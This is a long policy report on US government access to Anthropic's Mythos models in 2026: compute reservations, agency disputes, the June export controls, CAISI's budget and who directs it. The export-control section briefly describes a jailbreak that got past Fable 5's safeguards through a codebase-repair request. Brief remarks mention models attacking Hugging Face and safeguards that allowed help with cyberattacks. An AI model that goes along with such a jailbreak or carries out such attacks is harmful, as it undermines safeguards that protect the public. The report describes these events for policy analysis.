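Equal limits would badly harm the agency. A reservation protects it completely, and each company loses less than one scan a day compared with an equal percentage cut. The original 49 companies lose roughly half their scans under any of these rules, so they have a reason to oppose the expansion even if the agency is fully protected.

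A reservation can also waste capacity. If the agency uses only half of its 160 scans, the other 80 go unused unless the developer lends them to other users and can take them back at short notice.

Waits can grow even before demand exceeds supply, because requests arrive in bursts. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one machine and random arrivals, the average time to complete a request is

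*s* ÷ (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the time the work itself takes and *u* is the fraction of capacity in use. The first 50 users take up 94.4% of capacity. Adding just three companies raises that to 99.2% and makes the average request take seven times as long. A real cluster has many machines and copes better with bursts, but it also slows down as it fills up.

Even if Anthropic had as little computing capacity as officials feared, it could have reserved some for the government and still admitted the 70 organisations, with low usage limits until more chips arrived. There is no public evidence that any agency had capacity reserved for it.

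### Agencies competing for the same model

Access differed between government agencies. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". It ordered military contractors to remove Anthropic's software from their work for the armed forces, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

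Anthropic sued, and Fortune reported that District Judge Rita Lin blocked enforcement of Trump's directive to the agencies in March. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* explains that by mid-April Anthropic still could not take Pentagon contracts but could work with the rest of the government while the case continued. The NSA was using Mythos even though it is part of the Defense Department.

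Civilian agencies wanted the model because they help protect important industries. The Energy Department is responsible for securing the electric grid, and the Treasury for securing the financial system. With Mythos, they could look for weaknesses and tell companies and local governments how to prepare. An unnamed official, using the Pentagon's new name, told Axios that "every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic.

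The White House said it was looking for a safe way to provide access. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told agencies in April that they might get a modified version of Claude Mythos. But Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) reported that his office, the Office of Management and Budget, had no process under way to change its policy.

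Most of what the public knows about agencies' access comes from unnamed people:

| Agency | Access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| NSA | Already using it in April |
| CAISI | Reportedly testing it in April |
| Treasury | Negotiating in April, with no public date for access |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | None on 21 April, full access around 10 June |
| Other civilian agencies | Some still without access in June |

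CISA's absence was the most surprising, because it leads the defence of civilian government networks and advises industries such as banking and electricity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had lost more than a third of its staff and that Trump wanted to cut its budget by up to $707 million. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had slowed CISA's request for Mythos.

CISA got full access about nine weeks after Glasswing began. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, adds that the agency still lacked clear guidance from the White House. Reuters, in CNA's *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, reported on 6 July that a CISA team was scanning government software. Two people said the audits had found many vulnerabilities, but Reuters could not determine how serious they were.

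Officials at other agencies blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) quotes one person describing a "general prohibition" on further contact with Anthropic. Another said nobody had briefed them on the model. With no guidance from the White House, Anthropic itself briefed federal technology chiefs in early May.

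A fourth person was more sympathetic to the cyber office, saying it had sometimes lobbied for broader access. That person also warned that Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it. The cyber office did not respond to Washington Technology. These accounts show that some officials were frustrated, but not who in the White House decided they should wait, or on what basis.

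### The export controls of June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that passed suspected hacking requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was for selected organisations and had fewer restrictions.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Unlike the objection in April, this was a legal order. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

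US export law also has a *deemed export* rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, including Mythos Preview, stayed available.

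In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials had apparently issued the directive because they had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way round Fable's safeguards, that involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

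*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, describes a different concern stated by Lutnick, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries could use the models. But he did not explain why the restrictions had become necessary that week, so Anthropic had to guess what to fix.

The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in two steps:

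| Dates | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Selected organisations | General public |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | Organisations on the department's list | No customers |
| From 1 July | Selected organisations | General public |

In the first step, Lutnick waived the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For four days, a cabinet secretary rather than Anthropic had the final say over which customers could use Mythos 5.

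Lutnick then lifted the controls completely on 30 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. Political pressure also mattered. Transformer reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pushed the Commerce Department to reopen access. CAISI's tests of the model seem to have had little influence on the decision.

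### Did the Commerce Department have the authority?

The department used an *"is informed" notice*, a letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Harvard Law Review, the rule Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. He applied it to every foreign national, including, for example, a Canadian nurse with no connection to the military.

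The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent", but sees the models' reported hacking skills as some public evidence of the underlying risk. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

One difficulty is whether using a model counts as an export. A customer abroad types a question and receives an answer, but the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it. The government can reply that a model could help a hostile army wherever the servers are. That is a good reason for Congress to regulate access, but it doesn't show that Congress has already done so.

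Another dispute was about procedure. House members asked in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public. One export statute requires both steps before officials identify a new technology for control. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

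An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the order, and more than 30 people from industry and universities asked the administration to withdraw it. The controls lasted 18 days, which gave the court little time to rule. The legal question therefore matters mainly for the next model officials want to restrict.

On 6 October Anthropic announced a programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the level that matches their work. Glasswing members were to move to the "Specialized Access" level. The new procedure for choosing users is more open, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

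### Should the government come first?

A government agency can protect people who would never be Anthropic's customers. Intelligence officials may know which systems a hostile state is attacking, and federal networks hold records that citizens cannot choose to keep elsewhere. If compute is short, an agency responding to an attack can reasonably get access before a company doing routine checks.

Another argument for government control is that a model that can break into computers is potentially a weapon, and voters can remove a government but not the head of Anthropic. Anthropic partly agrees. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process.

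But much of the software that government relies on belongs to private companies or open-source projects, and usually only its maintainers can fix it. Denying those maintainers access to Mythos to save capacity for an agency could leave that agency's own computers exposed for longer. The NSA also has mixed incentives, because a flaw that threatens American networks may be useful for spying on foreign ones. The public can't tell how the agency balances defense against spying.

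Government priority also did little for civilian defence in April and May. The NSA had the model while CISA, the agency responsible for civilian networks, waited, so any capacity officials protected was not yet helping CISA. A published order of priority, with CISA near the top and a fixed amount of reserved capacity, would have addressed the concern about compute better than a private objection to new users.

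The harm from the delays is hard to measure. Five weeks is 10–20% of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic thought defenders had before similar models became common. That would be a serious loss for a hospital supplier or a water company that could have used the time to fix flaws. In June, by contrast, organisations that already had Mythos Preview could keep using it, so the controls deprived them only of the newer model's improvements. No public evidence appears to link a successful attack to either delay.

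The evidence of what early access achieved is better. Glasswing's first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. The security researcher Patrick Garrity estimated that by September less than 1% of discovered flaws had been fixed and only 10% disclosed. If his figures are roughly right, many organisations needed more engineers to fix flaws at least as much as they needed more time with Mythos.

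## The budget of the US government's AI testing centre

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, and it had borrowed a third of that. Legislators, the administration and outside experts have since proposed annual budgets of $20 million to $100 million. Congress had not settled on any of them by the start of December 2026.

### What CAISI has to do

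CAISI is part of NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its attention towards national security and foreign AI, and a month later the administration's AI Action Plan gave it a long list of tasks. The think tank IFP, which has estimated what those tasks would cost, sorts them into four groups:

- bringing AI experts into government
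- developing tests and standards
- tracking new American and foreign models and testing them
- sharing the results, working with companies and representing the United States in international standards bodies

The Action Plan recommends these tasks but has no legal force. Congress's spending deal for fiscal year 2026 directs NIST to compare American and Chinese AI capabilities and to evaluate foreign models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

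Testing a model takes more work than running a list of questions through it. A model's score depends on the software tools and instructions it is given, so testers have to try several combinations to see the best it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning, because it may have solved a problem by trying every possible answer, or failed because the question contained a mistake. CAISI can download open models, including many Chinese ones, and start testing at once, but it needs an agreement with the developer to test a closed model before release.

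Other agencies also want CAISI's advice on whether they can safely use a particular AI system. They can pay CAISI for an evaluation under the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy services from another.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as drafted in mid-June, would write CAISI and its duties into law for five years. Those duties include running classified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, studying how attackers steal or tamper with models, defining within 180 days which systems count as frontier systems, and sending Congress a report every year.

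The House science committee added more to the bill on 25 June, approving three amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking AI systems that carry out AI research. It did not change the funding level.

### Why the published budgets differ

Four figures for CAISI's budget are in circulation, and all of them are correct for what they measure:

| Figure | What it covers |
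|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress told NIST to spend on CAISI in fiscal 2026 |
| $11 million | The starting point for NIST's fiscal 2027 request |
| $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan |
| $55 million | The least Congress told NIST to spend on all its AI research in fiscal 2026 |

President Trump signed the 2026 spending deal into law on 23 January, according to the Congressional Research Service. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the deal as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. The deal also gave NAIRR $30 million, three times CAISI's maximum.

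The $11 million probably includes an adjustment for inflation. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $947,000 to its AI budget for rising costs before it asks for anything new. If NIST assigned all of that to CAISI, the sums fit exactly:

$10 million + $0.947 million + $16.053 million = $27 million,

where the last item on the left is the increase NIST wants. A presentation two months later gives the total as $28 million. There, Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, show CAISI growing by $17 million from a base of $11 million. But NIST's AI budget grows by $17 million only if the count starts before the inflation adjustment, so the presentation seems to have counted the adjustment twice. The $27 million in the formal submission is the safer figure.

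The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government computing. The fund lent CAISI $10 million across fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and IFP counts $5 million in each year. NIST's accounts show a 2025 transfer of $4.3 million for "IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund. This was probably part of the loan.

Part of the $15 million was a loan, so the total is a poor guide to what CAISI can afford in later years. Unless some of the loan was left over, CAISI began fiscal year 2027 with a third less than it had the year before. It may also have to pay the loan back. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, proposed an amendment on reimbursing loans but withdrew it.

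Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AI companies' own spending multiplied over the same period.

NIST's budget lists 93 posts for all its AI work in fiscal 2026, and CAISI has only some of them. If CAISI's share of the posts matched its share of the money, it would have about 18. Under IFP's cost assumptions, described below, $15 million would pay for about 33. Both estimates are rough, but on either one CAISI would be far smaller than Britain's AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff.

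### The administration's request and the House bill

The administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from about $11 million to $27 million in fiscal 2027. Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million to research and published evaluations aimed at "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

NIST would create 34 posts with the money. Most would be for researchers, engineers and computer specialists, and two would be for experts in offensive hacking. Because recruitment takes time, NIST assumes that the new posts will be empty for a quarter of the first year on average, so it expects the work of 25 full-time staff that year.

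Pay and benefits account for less than a third of the increase:

| Use of the increase | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $5.1 million |
| Research contracts | $3.0 million |
| Other outside services | $2.1 million |
| Communications and utilities | $1.9 million |
| Equipment | $1.8 million |
| Everything else | $2.1 million |

With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year instead of five from 2029 onwards. That makes 31 extra reports over the five years to 2031, at about $2.6 million each if the increase continued every year. The cost per evaluation would be lower, because CAISI would also do work it can't publish. But Congress can't use a target for published reports to check the unpublished work, and the target gives CAISI a reason to run several quick tests rather than one difficult one.

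The House bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. This is less than the administration requested, and the authorization would not itself provide any money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports his explanation that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed, and that this would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0.

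Obernolte returned to the subject at a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. He told Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that CAISI would end up needing "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that the centre needed more money but did not name a sum.

Lofgren said she would have voted for the withdrawn amendment, so it was more than symbolic. But neither Obernolte nor the committee has published a calculation behind the $100 million. In June, legislators added duties to a bill without knowing what they would cost.

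CAISI's legal status may also become tied to the larger dispute over state AI laws. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft, would both establish the centre in law and override many state AI laws. Members of Congress who want a stronger CAISI but also want states to keep their powers would have to choose between the two.

### How IFP arrives at $84 million

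The most detailed public estimate of CAISI's needs comes from IFP, which spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and looked at staffing at AISI and elsewhere. It describes two versions of CAISI. A "limited" one, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests and write baseline standards but could do little with industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" one, at $84 million, could carry out everything in the Action Plan:

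| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, standards bodies and industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and compute | About $32 million |
| **Total** | **Up to $84 million** |

Nearly all of this depends on the number of employees. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for everyone, the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. That makes about $351,000 a person. It adds 10% for further overheads, and then, on top of that sum, 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. The full cost of one employee is

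$351,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $456,000.

At that price, the proposals would pay for the following numbers of people:

| Annual budget | Proposed by | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | CAISI's actual budget in fiscal 2026 | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP, limited version | 57 |
| $27 million | Administration | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP, equipped version | 184 |
| $100 million | Obernolte | 219 |

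NIST's own request comes to $472,000 for each of the 34 new posts, within 4% of IFP's figure. NIST plans for lower salaries than IFP does, averaging about $146,000, and more spending on contracts and equipment, but the similar totals suggest that IFP has not inflated the cost of an employee.

The number of employees is harder to defend. IFP used AISI as one of its models, so it is unsurprising that its total is close to AISI's budget. The number of support staff also looks high. IFP says it assumed six to ten technical employees for each support employee. If the first four items in its breakdown are all pay, those ratios give a total of $74–79 million, not $84 million. The difference is small, and IFP gives its total as "up to" $84 million.

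IFP also assumes that most of the work of building tests is done early, because a finished test can run for many years before it needs major changes. That may be true of a test for one well-understood danger, but it is doubtful for cyberattacks, where IFP describes Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a jump that caught the government largely unprepared. Officials learn very little from a test that every new model passes, so CAISI may have to keep its test builders for longer than IFP expects.

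The allowance for compute is the least convincing part. At 8%, it comes to about $5.7 million a year, which would buy about 146 H100 chips at the price the NSF paid in San Diego. CAISI could instead pay developers to run their models. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks, CAISI tries each one ten times, and the model writes ten million tokens per attempt. At the $125 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, those 10 billion tokens would cost $1.25 million, so the year's compute budget would pay for four evaluations. If each attempt used ten times as many tokens, a single evaluation would cost $12.5 million.

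AISI has warned that low-budget tests can miss dangerous abilities, so the longer runs may be the ones worth doing. Tripling IFP's allowance for compute would raise the total to about $95 million, close to Obernolte's figure. A developer might waive its charges for an official test, but then the developer, rather than CAISI, would decide how thorough the test could be.

IFP's weaker argument is that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AISI as a share of the government budget. Testing a model costs the same in both countries. How much an evaluator needs depends on the number of models, the range of dangers and the depth of the tests, none of which grows with a country's tax revenue.

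### A larger CAISI in a smaller NIST

The administration wants to more than double CAISI's budget while cutting that of its parent agency, NIST, by 54%. It can propose both because CAISI's budget is so small. The proposed $16 million increase is less than 1% of what NIST received in 2026.

The 54% figure also overstates the cut to NIST's own work. The request is $993 million below the 2026 level, but two-thirds of that ($663 million) is money that members of Congress had set aside for particular outside projects, which the administration left out. The request would also end federal support for a $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers. Leaving aside the members' projects, NIST's budget would fall by 28%.

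AI is the only field in NIST's laboratories that would gain funding. NIST would cut nine other programmes by $145 million in total. Basic measurement science would lose the most, at $53 million. The budget for biotechnology would fall by 35%, and the budget for cybersecurity and privacy by 5%. These programmes would keep their staff positions but have less for contracts, grants and equipment.

Some of those cuts could make CAISI's work harder. Its staff need advice from biologists to test whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen, and NIST employs 140 full-time people in biotechnology. A biologist with no budget for laboratory supplies can still review a model's answers, but would find it harder to check whether a procedure works in practice.

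A similar but smaller shift happened in 2026, when NIST's AI budget rose from $51 million to $56 million while the total for its laboratories fell by $13 million. In a March presentation also called *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal said that NIST would protect the administration's priorities and spread the reduction over everything else.

The House's spending bill would cut funding for NIST research to $725 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is $119 million less than in 2026 and $4 million less than the administration requested. If NIST's AI work got the $73 million the administration requested out of that total, funding for everything else in the laboratories would shrink by about 17%. If CAISI got IFP's figure of $84 million instead of $27 million, the rest would shrink by 24%. The committee would have to raise the total to equip CAISI well and keep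 the laboratories healthy.

IFP suggests that NIST could itself move money to CAISI, because NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of a research account of about $1.1 billion. However, some of that account pays for projects requested by members of Congress. The NIST laboratories' share was $844 million in 2026. Raising CAISI's 2026 budget to IFP's figure for an equipped version would take another $69 million, or about 8% of that share.

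The law also limits such transfers. The 2026 spending deal bars agencies from cutting more than 5% of a programme's money or staff without approval from Congress, MeriTalk reported, and it caps CAISI's funding at $10 million. NIST could probably ask the appropriations committees for permission, but it could not make CAISI five times larger without their knowledge.

### The position before 11 December

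The House Appropriations Committee approved its Commerce, Justice, Science bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The close vote suggests that the final law will differ from this bill, because the Senate usually needs 60 votes.

On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft of the bill, which it had yet to debate and amend, six weeks into the fiscal year the bill is supposed to fund. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* says in its opening pages that the bill supports AI research at NIST, the NSF and the national weather and oceans agency, but that sentence commits no particular sum to testing.

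A week later, both the amounts and the protective conditions were still unsettled, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding. The foundation found that the Senate had kept most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels. This would be good for NIST's laboratories, but it would help CAISI only if senators also moved money to it within a flat total budget.

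The stopgap law funds CAISI at last year's rate of $10 million a year. This gives it about $2 million for the 72 days to 11 December, compared with $5.3 million under the administration's request. NIST probably can't fill the 34 new posts under the stopgap, because they would count as a new activity. Each additional month without a full-year law costs CAISI about $1.3 million of the increase the administration asked for, and pushes the new employees' start further into 2027.

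In April, 26 organisations, including universities, software companies and IFP, urged the House committee to raise NIST's AI funding and CAISI's share of it. They did not specify an amount in their letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). This made it easy for a wide coalition to sign, but gave the committee no figure to accept or reject.

The administration has other ways to help in the short term. IFP points to the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off investments. The fund would suit a secure room or a rack of processors, but it would be a bad way to pay permanent staff, whose salaries recur every year. Other agencies could also lend employees to CAISI free of charge.

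### CAISI and AISI

AISI's budget is almost six times CAISI's if CAISI's includes the loan, as it does in the section on the United Kingdom. Without the loan, CAISI has about $11 million and the ratio is about eight to one. The figure without the loan is the better one to use for fiscal 2027, at least until Congress passes a new budget. The administration's $27 million would reduce the ratio to a little over three, and IFP's $84 million would almost close the gap.

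Both ratios cover more than testing. AISI also gives grants to outside researchers and runs a large research programme of its own, so it doesn't spend six or eight times as much as CAISI on examining models. But the ratios probably understate AISI's advantage in compute, because it has priority access to a national supercomputer that the government paid for separately. CAISI can turn to the Energy Department's laboratories for knowledge of nuclear weapons and to NIST's own scientists for much else, and most of those people are paid from other budgets.

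### What more money would buy

More money would let CAISI hire more people, though perhaps not the ones it most needs. The highest salary in NIST's plan for the 34 posts is $169,279, for one of two senior hacking specialists. Kratsios told the House hearing that qualified testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", a few years in government between other jobs. Some experts would accept lower pay for a while because the work is interesting or important. But testers who expect to return to the industry may hesitate to offend it.

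The House bill is more direct. It would let CAISI ignore the normal pay scales and offer salaries up to the vice president's. The June draft limited this to 15 people. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment as well. Fifteen well-paid experts would make a big difference to a centre with a few dozen employees, but less to one with IFP's figure of 184.

Higher salaries would also raise IFP's estimate. IFP calculates every other cost as a percentage of pay, so a 50% rise for everyone would lift the total from $84 million to $126 million. That overstates the effect, because processors don't cost more when salaries rise. The extra salaries alone would cost about $18 million.

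Secure facilities and security clearances take time to obtain, even with funding. CAISI can pay to build a room for classified work, but its new employees would still have to wait to be cleared. IFP expects the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, so CAISI wouldn't have to build everything itself. CAISI would then depend on how much time those departments could spare, and the Energy Department has its own AI programme to staff.

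CAISI could also waste a large budget on work that others already do. Companies are good at measuring their models' general capabilities, and IFP assigns few employees to that task in either version of CAISI. Public money is best spent on tests that need classified knowledge and on tests that a company has a reason not to do thoroughly.

Private donations are another possible source of money. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships or joint projects more flexibly than an agency can, but some of the most likely donors make the models that CAISI tests. IFP says that CAISI's core work would still need appropriations. The case for continuing to fund it that way is strong, because $84 million is a small amount for the federal government, about one five-hundredth of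 what the Pentagon requested for AI data centres.

A larger budget would not give CAISI the right to test a model before its release. Under the House bill, its agreements with developers would remain voluntary, and its director would have no power to make or enforce rules. With 184 employees instead of 33, CAISI could test models faster and more thoroughly, and developers might cooperate more readily with an evaluator that finds faults their own staff missed, as AISI has done. But if a company refused, CAISI would have to wait until the model was released to test it.

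The bill is instead meant to encourage developers to cooperate. CAISI could not publish information from a developer without its consent, and no federal, state or local authority could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. Early testing would be less risky for developers, but the public might never see the most important details of the evaluations it paid for.

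## Who directs the US testing centre's work

Formally, CAISI answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the secretary of commerce. In 2026, White House officials pushed out one of its directors, reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, and planned to have senior staff report to them instead. An executive order in June also put other agencies in charge of deciding which models the government should examine before release.

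### What the person in charge decides

CAISI probably has between 18 and 33 employees, on the rough estimates in the previous section, so testing one model often means postponing another. It finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release on 16 June, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). If two developers each offered a closed model for the same 30 days, a team working at that speed could test only one properly.

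Whoever directs the staff makes that choice, and also decides whether the team spends its three weeks on hacking, biological weapons or a little of both, and who gets the results. A finding about a model's weak safeguards could be useful to the NSA, the developer and a hospital considering buying the model. If only the NSA sees it, the hospital has to do its own tests or guess. If no official with power over the model reads it, CAISI has used three weeks that it could have spent on something else.

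### Two directors in four months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. He left after four days, when the White House abruptly asked him to resign, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites the Washington Post as saying the White House did this because it had realised he used to work for Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court.

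It is reasonable to object to a director who has just left a company he would have to test. But the administration doesn't seem to have applied this as a general rule, because Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, stayed on as CAISI's head of AI safety. Some officials thought the real reason for the objection was the feud with Anthropic. Excluding everyone who has worked at an AI developer would also make it hard to find qualified staff, since few people learn to test frontier models anywhere else.

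Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and the administration gave no reason. He was the third testing chief to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and still held both jobs in November. Because he also runs NIST, he has less time than a full-time director to argue for CAISI's priorities.

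### What the June order assigns

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create two things: a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and a voluntary framework for examining the most capable ones before release. It calls these "covered frontier models" and divides the work as follows:

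| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Create the classified tests and the voluntary framework |
| Director of the NSA | Determines what counts as a covered frontier model |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the tests, the framework and the determination |
| Commerce Department, through the director of NIST | Advises on the tests and the framework |
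| CAISI | None named |

The NSA director does not have to consult Commerce about which models are covered. Commerce nearly had no part at all, because a draft from May left the commerce secretary out of the consultations, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with those officials to choose the partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. In the dispute over Claude Mythos, White House officials had informally sought roughly the same early access and say in who got the model next. A developer can refuse, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or approval.

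The order is less clear about who may see the results. It directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, read this as giving the NSA control over sharing. The phrase may refer only to deciding which models are covered.

The order also provides no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the new clearinghouse on software flaws that the order requires it to set up. Nor does the order specify who will do much of the technical work. CAISI already has people who can do it, and Transformer reported in July that it was expected to play a "crucial" role in the new voluntary standards. If so, its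 staff may spend their time on tests that other agencies have chosen. The order covers only hacking, so taking on more of this work would leave CAISI's staff less time for biological and chemical dangers.

CAISI's legal position remains the same. Under the order, departments and their heads keep the authority the law gives them, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still let CAISI run and publish its own tests.

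### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Testing continued inside the government. The Journal's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, also said White House officials had made CAISI take down an announcement in May about working with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

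The same sources described a fight within the administration. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to count for more in testing, and the order was a victory for them. Other officials were annoyed because they thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that the whole administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross. In the quoted statement, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

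If officials did give the instruction, it wasn't a complete ban, or they relaxed it. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and by mid-November it had also released guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. But in late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest evaluation on CAISI's page. The page showed nothing on Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese open model that also came out on 17 July.

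The GLM-5.2 findings illustrate what the public loses when such reports stop. CAISI found that the model's general abilities were similar to those of an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities to those of one released only four months earlier. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison, but it seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. Companies can use all of these findings when choosing a model, and a summary at this level of detail gives attackers very little help.

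### Did anyone use CAISI's tests in June?

CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, even though CAISI is part of that department. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, and that Fall was briefed on what it could do. But Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's discussions, including Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and the White House staff secretary, and none of the seven was from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, and Financial Express cites a Politico report that he led talks on restoring access.

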